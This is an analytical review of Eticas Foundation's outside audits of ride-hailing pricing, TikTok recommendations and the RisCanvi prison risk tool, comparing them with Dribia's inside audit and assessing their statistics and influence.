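The Taxi Project had enough data for a better test. It could have removed the effects of the hour, day, weather and large events, and checked whether the companies' remaining price changes still matched. It could also have checked whether one company repeatedly followed another's price changes a few minutes later when demand was steady. Even these checks would not prove an agreement, because a company may lawfully watch a rival's prices and respond. Proof would probably require internal documents or details of the algorithms.

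In 2024 the Taxi Project used the audit to support a complaint to Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, that the companies' algorithms amounted to a cartel. The CNMC found no signs of an infringement and closed the case, according to its *Acuerdo de no incoación y archivo de las actuaciones* (2025). *Hub & Spoke Practices in the Era of Digital Platforms*, a legal commentary from Wolters Kluwer, says the CNMC's analysis of coordinated prices focused mainly on each company's relationship with its own drivers. The decision is therefore better evidence about those relationships than about whether the three companies' algorithms follow one another.

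Eticas' wording is stronger outside the guide. The guide says the correlations indicate "possible price collusion", while the audit report says they suggest that the algorithms are colluding. The web page states without qualification that the platforms "engage in price-fixing". Brave New Europe, covering the launch, wrote that the study had found the companies in breach of the law.

The web page also states that Uber keeps 40 per cent of tips. This figure comes from a lawsuit that passengers in San Francisco filed in 2014 and later settled. In Spain, the auditors interviewed drivers and a fleet manager, who complained that payments were opaque. The auditors did not measure what share of tips anyone kept.

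### Fares and neighbourhood income

Eticas first planned to study price discrimination with trip records from Uber passengers in Madrid, but too few people donated them. Instead, it collected fares for 20 short routes in Madrid and Málaga and compared the price per kilometre with local incomes.

The correlation between income and fares was −0.37, not 0.37 as given on the web page, and it applied only to Cabify. Cabify's fares therefore tended to be lower where incomes were higher. Squaring the correlation gives 0.14, so income accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in Cabify's fares. The correlation was −0.27 for Bolt and −0.11 for Uber, but Eticas singled out Uber in its conclusions as the company whose algorithm could discriminate.

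With 20 routes, a correlation of −0.37 has a p-value of about 0.11, not the 0.001 that Eticas printed. Two trips in a poor part of Málaga account for much of the correlation. Cabify charged €12.48 for each, although one was twice as long as the other. Every other trip cost between €4.50 and €5.80. The printed fares and distances give a correlation nearer to −0.30, which weakens to about −0.13 without those two trips. A brief surge in demand could explain both fares. To find out, Eticas would have needed to repeat the requests at different times, as the Taxi Project did on its routes.

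### TikTok: 1,620 videos but only nine accounts

Eticas Foundation says the TikTok audit tested whether recommendations varied with a user's attitude to migration, the politics of the user's city and the stage of the 2022 US midterm elections. The auditors created nine sock puppet accounts, one for each combination of three attitudes and three types of city. A bot trained them by watching, liking and sharing political videos about migration. The auditors then analysed 1,620 recommended videos, 180 per account. The recommendations varied little and included almost no political videos about migration.

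The sample is smaller than it looks from the number of videos, because videos shown to the same account are not independent. The comparison of attitudes is between three groups of three accounts. Each combination also had only one account, so if two accounts had received different videos, the auditors could not have known whether attitude or chance was responsible. Two or more identical accounts for each combination would have shown how much recommendations vary by chance.

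The audit is reasonable evidence that these accounts did not fall into a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos about migration. It can't rule out smaller differences, or strong personalisation for real people who use the phone app for months. The bot used TikTok in a browser, and the platform may not have treated its behaviour as genuine interest. Training a few more accounts on an uncontroversial subject such as football would have been a simple way to check this. If those feeds had filled with football, the lack of migration videos would be much better evidence that TikTok personalises political content weakly; if not, the training had probably failed.

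### Guarding against a one-sided search

The guide tells auditors who find no bias to refine their method, but it doesn't tell those who do find bias to question theirs, for example by checking whether the bias would disappear under a different method. It recommends validating results "whenever possible" but doesn't explain how.

Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. On a system with no bias, a single test at the usual 5 per cent significance level has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly indicating bias. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, and with 20 it is 64 per cent. Eticas compared five characteristics in the VioGén audit. In the ride-hailing audit, the bigger problem was selection, because the web page featured the pair of companies and the region with the highest correlations.

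Eticas Foundation asks that each research question contain a "verifiable proposition". Auditors could go further by publishing a dated plan before they collect or open the data. The plan would name the groups, the metric, the smallest gap that matters and the result that would count against the hypothesis. The TikTok questions didn't specify such a result. Many hostile videos would have been worrying, but Eticas also treated the near-absence of political videos as a problem.

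A plan would also have shown in advance that the VioGén comparison was weak. With 21 childless women and 100 mothers, a conventional test would reliably detect only gaps of about 33 percentage points or more. Eticas could then have treated the comparison as exploratory or looked for more cases from other years.

Fixed plans suit interviews less well, because interviews are useful partly for revealing problems that nobody expected. Auditors can still treat these discoveries as hypotheses and test them on new data. Requiring new data would also make the guide's advice on refinement safer. Auditors could change their method after a negative result, provided they collected new data and published both attempts. This requirement matters most when a partner is preparing a complaint, because the partner has little reason to ask for another test once the first has produced a useful result.

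## A comparison with an inside audit, and who has adopted the method

Eticas and another Spanish firm, Dribia, each published an audit in 2024 of RisCanvi, a tool that scores the risks posed by prisoners in Catalonia. Eticas worked from outside, while Dribia had the justice department's data and source code. Comparing their results is therefore a good test of what an adversarial audit gets right and what it misses.

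Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. Staff are supposed to assess each prisoner every six months, and the results inform decisions on parole, temporary leave and prison conditions. The tool covers five risks: self-harm, violence in prison, breach of sentence (such as not returning from leave), general reoffending and violent reoffending. A short version, the screening, uses 10 risk factors and gives a low or high rating. The complete version uses 43 factors and adds a medium rating. Prisoners rated high in the screening go on to the complete version, and violent offenders start with it.

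### Two audits of the same tool

The outside audit is Eticas Foundation's *Automating (In)Justice*, made with the human rights organisation Irídia. The justice department commissioned the inside audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024).

| | Eticas Foundation | Dribia Data Research |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Adversarial | Cooperative |
| Data | Public records of about 3,600 people released in 2015 | 220,672 assessments from 2010 to 2021, plus 3,562 records of people released in 2015 |
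| Knowledge of the formulas | Reverse engineering | Source code and documentation |
| Interviews | Prisoners, lawyers and psychologists | Prison officials, RisCanvi's main developer and other experts |
| Groups compared | People with difficult backgrounds | Women and men, foreigners and Spaniards, people under and over 30 |
| Verdict | Not reliable or fair enough | As accurate as similar tools abroad, with no serious discriminatory bias in the complete version |

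Both audits apparently used the same group of people released in 2015, whom government researchers followed until 2020. In these records, 855 people had no risk factors listed, and nobody had results for both versions of the tool. Dribia filled many of these gaps by linking the records to the prison service's own files, which an outsider could not have done.

Neither audit started from a neutral position. El Periódico (2021) quoted Galdon-Clavell as warning that RisCanvi could overestimate the danger from disadvantaged prisoners and help keep them in prison. Dribia lists three prison service officials on the audit team, alongside three of its own staff.

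### How well RisCanvi predicts

Dribia Data Research relied mainly on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for the complete version, counting only high ratings as predictions of trouble.

| Risk | AUC | Recall | False positive rate |
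|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.80 | 49% | 12% |
| Violence in prison | 0.75 | 56% | 21% |
| Breach of sentence | 0.64 | 44% | 24% |
| Reoffending in general | 0.65 | 19% | 6% |
| Violent reoffending | 0.68 | 28% | 10% |

In 2026, Eticas stated that RisCanvi's outcomes were statistically random for 7,713 prisoners. Desmarais reports in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* that the audit itself gave 7,713 as roughly the number of people whose cases RisCanvi affected in 2022, so the figure is not the audit's sample size.

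The outcomes were related to what people did after their release, so they weren't random in that sense either. Dribia's percentages imply that 46 of 166 violent reoffenders (28 per cent) had a high rating, compared with 207 of the 2,085 other people (10 per cent). A difference this large would almost never arise by chance.

The same figures do support a milder criticism of the tool's accuracy. Of the 253 people it rated high for violent reoffending, 207 had no violent reoffence on record, and it missed 120 of the 166 people who had one. For reoffending in general, it missed 595 of the 732 people who reoffended. Those ratings were correct 69 per cent of the time, but predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct 67 per cent.

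A later study with inside data found the same weakness. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) tested RisCanvi on 1,881 people released in 2019 and found that it missed 84 per cent of those who reoffended. RisCanvi's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders, was 55 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. Dribia's data gives 56 per cent. Singh and Castillo also built simple scoring models that reached about 70 per cent but wrongly flagged many more people.

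Dribia attributed the missed cases largely to cut-offs that keep false alarms low. If medium ratings also count as predictions, recall for violence in prison rises from 56 to 82 per cent, but the false positive rate rises from 21 to 46 per cent. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, the psychologist who led RisCanvi's design, made a similar point to Desmarais, saying that those in charge can choose how to balance missed cases against false alarms.

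The two audits therefore differ more about the standard RisCanvi should meet than about its accuracy. Dribia compared it with tools such as COMPAS in the United States, while Eticas asked whether it gives prisoners, lawyers and judges the assurance they need. A tool can match its foreign equivalents without giving that assurance.

The government has made the results sound better than they are. Officials put RisCanvi's success rate at 75 to 80 per cent, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents...* (2025). These numbers match Dribia's AUCs for violence in prison and self-harm, which are not percentages of correct predictions.

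### Whether the scoring is arbitrary

Eticas Foundation reported "arbitrary correlations" between risk factors and concluded that RisCanvi assigned risk inconsistently. Dribia could read the formulas, which use points that experts chose in 2010 for three of the five risks. In the screening for violence in prison, a history of violence, misconduct in prison and a drug or alcohol problem add three points each. A lack of money adds two, and being convicted, as opposed to awaiting trial, subtracts three. A convicted prisoner with a history of violence and no money scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, which is below the cut-off of 5 and gives a low rating.

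The same answers should therefore always produce the same rating. When Dribia rebuilt the ten formulas (one for each risk in each version), six matched more than 99 per cent of the recorded ratings, and the worst matched 92 per cent. An outsider could easily think this system is inconsistent, because each formula ignores many of the factors and weights the rest differently.

The choice of weights is easier to criticise. Dribia noted that other experts might have chosen different ones. The formula for general reoffending takes its weights from past data and gives the most weight to education and uninterrupted time in prison, but neither factor was important in a newer model that Dribia trained. Dribia did not test whether two staff members would answer the questions the same way for the same prisoner. If they wouldn't, ratings could be inconsistent even though the formula is fixed.

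Inside access also exposed a discrepancy that public data could not have revealed. The documentation for the breach-of-sentence screening gave a cut-off of 3.20, but the code used 0.97. The screening flagged none of the prisoners who went on to commit a breach.

### Bias against whom?

Dribia divided the error rates of women, foreigners and people under 30 by those of men, Spaniards and older people, and accepted ratios between 0.8 and 1.2. It checked only false positives for the complete version, because a high rating can lead to restrictions, and only false negatives for the screening, because a prisoner whose risk goes unnoticed may never get a complete assessment. Eight ratios fell outside the accepted range.

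| Version and error | Risk | Groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, false positives | Self-harm | Foreigners to Spaniards | 0.50 |
| Complete, false positives | Reoffending in general | Foreigners to Spaniards | 0.56 |
| Complete, false positives | Breach of sentence | Foreigners to Spaniards | 0.72 |
| Screening, false negatives | Reoffending in general | Foreigners to Spaniards | 1.90 |
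| Screening, false negatives | Violent reoffending | Foreigners to Spaniards | 1.25 |
| Screening, false negatives | Self-harm | Women to men | 1.34 |
| Screening, false negatives | Reoffending in general | Women to men | 0.62 |
| Screening, false negatives | Self-harm | Under 30 to over 30 | 1.27 |

The complete version passed because Dribia counted a gap as discrimination only if the historically disadvantaged group had more errors. Spaniards who did not reoffend were about 1.8 times as likely as foreigners to have a high rating for general reoffending, so this gap did not count. Singh and Castillo cite Dribia's audit as evidence of significant disparities between nationals and foreigners. They also measured false negatives, which Dribia had not compared between groups for the complete version, and found that the highest and lowest group rates differed by 15 percentage points.

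The effects of missing a risk depend on the type of risk. A prisoner whose risk of self-harm goes unnoticed may not get help, while missing a risk of reoffending may benefit the prisoner and endanger other people.

An audit that uses inside data can still contain mistakes. Dribia reported that the screening missed 89 per cent of all self-harm cases. At that overall rate, the miss rate for women could be 1.34 times the rate for men only if women made up more than half of these cases, which is unlikely when most of the prisoners are men. In press coverage, Desmarais wrongly wrote that RisCanvi had failed to detect risk among under-30s who were violent in prison. Dribia found that the complete version produced more false alarms for this group, within the accepted range.

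Eticas was concerned about a different bias. Women in AI's *Announcing the Results of the First DIVERSIFAIR Audit* (2024) reports that factors prisoners cannot change biased the ratings against people with difficult backgrounds. Dribia did not compare prisoners by income or background, so its results do not refute this. They give some grounds for concern, since a lack of money adds points and people convicted of property crimes tended to have more false positives. An auditor would need to compare error rates for poorer and better-off prisoners to settle the question.

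The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* warns that incomplete data is more likely to make disparities look too small, so limited data did not necessarily lead Eticas to exaggerate bias. But this tendency can't show that a particular finding is correct, and the Eticas Foundation's online summary gives no error rates for any group.

### The developer's reply and the value of interviews

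Andrés Pueyo told Desmarais that the algorithm had changed substantially since 2015, the year of Eticas' data, and that in 2016 it began to distinguish between types of reoffending. Dribia's history of the tool only partly supports him. The current formulas for general reoffending and breach of sentence date from 2017. Ratings from 2015 cannot show how well those formulas work, so Dribia applied them to the older records. But the formulas for violent reoffending, violence in prison and self-harm still use the weights from 2010 and cut-offs from 2011, and RisCanvi had separate formulas for four risks from the beginning.

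Eticas' interviews covered questions that Dribia's audit did not. Eticas Foundation found that prisoners lacked legal support and did not know about the system or their own ratings, and that lawyers and psychologists often did not fully understand the system. Dribia interviewed no prisoners and saw the software only in a demonstration. Both audits found a lack of transparency, however. Dribia found that the code had no documentation and that any change depended on one outside consultant, and it recommended publishing the code.

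Eticas also criticised the fact that staff change fewer than 5 per cent of RisCanvi's results. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* had already reported an official's statement that staff agreed with the algorithm at least 95 per cent of the time. As with VioGén, the figure does not measure how carefully staff considered each rating.

Error rates also leave out prisoners who have no valid rating. Ara describes a study, co-written by Andrés Pueyo, of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022. At the time of the incident, 5,785 of them had no valid assessment, so a more accurate formula would have made no difference for them.

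### From citations to official endorsement

The lowest level of adoption is a mention or a listing. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Automating (In)Justice*, for example, is a directory entry for the RisCanvi audit. The entry makes the audit easier to find but is not evidence that anyone has used the method.

Use by partners is better documented. The RisCanvi audit was the first in DIVERSIFAIR, a project on overlapping forms of discrimination in AI, funded by the EU's Erasmus+ programme. Eticas is a partner in the project, and Women in AI is responsible for publicising the results. Women in AI's announcement said that no one had scrutinised RisCanvi before Eticas, but Dribia had completed its first report in February 2023, and another firm had reviewed the algorithm in 2017.

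DIVERSIFAIR also produced a successor to the 2023 guide. Women in AI's *Empowering Communities to Audit AI* (2025) announced the guide to community-led audits in December 2025 and named Eticas as its developer. Like the earlier guide, it offers seven methods for auditors without inside access. Eticas Foundation's *Latest News* calls it the 2026 guide and says it covers seven cases in four countries over nearly a decade. A companion paper suggests American equivalents for five of Eticas' completed audits and identifies possible funders. So far, mainly Eticas itself has extended the method, with public money and help from partners.

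No organisation without ties to Eticas is known to have followed the guide, though one may have. Such an audit would be hard to recognise unless the auditors credited Eticas, because scraping, sock puppets and interviews are all older than the guide. *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (2024), the University of Valencia's study of VioGén, RisCanvi and a third tool, independently examines two of the systems that Eticas audited, but this overlap does not show that it used the guide.

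Official endorsement of the method is also limited. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published the *Checklist for AI Auditing*, but Galdon-Clavell wrote it for the Board's programme for outside experts, and it makes the adversarial audit optional. Eticas' *AI Audit Leaflet* (2026) draws on another paper she wrote for the same programme, which proposed short, standard summaries of audits, similar to nutrition labels. European regulators have evidently been willing to commission her advice, but that does not commit them to using the method.

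Eticas' research suggests that independent audits of any kind remain rare in much of the world. A paper announced on Eticas Foundation's news page reports fewer than twenty published audits of deployed AI systems over the past decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. The same regions have hundreds of documented public-sector algorithms. The count depends on what qualifies as an independent audit, and it does not measure how many auditors have used Eticas' guide.

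### Changes credited to the audits

The clearest claim of influence is the Ana Bella Foundation's statement about VioGén 2, published by Galdon-Clavell and colleagues. The foundation was a partner in the VioGén audit and conducted its interviews, so it is reporting on its own success. A ministry document crediting the audit, or a change that closely matched one of its recommendations, would be better evidence.

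The ministry also faced criticism from others. Desmarais mentions a New York Times investigation into the case of a woman whose husband killed her after VioGén had rated her as low risk. Even if the audit influenced the update, its effect would be difficult to separate from that of such coverage.

The audited companies have conceded little. YouTube responded to the audit of its platform by telling Computer Weekly that it does not allow hate speech. The Taxi Project's complaint about ride-hailing prices ended without a finding against the companies.

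Catalonia's justice department told Ara in February 2025 that it planned to recalibrate RisCanvi that year. Dribia had recommended at least reviewing the cut-offs, and Andrés Pueyo had acknowledged a "mismatch in the prediction" after his own study. The department cited the audit it had commissioned, and Ara's article does not mention Eticas.
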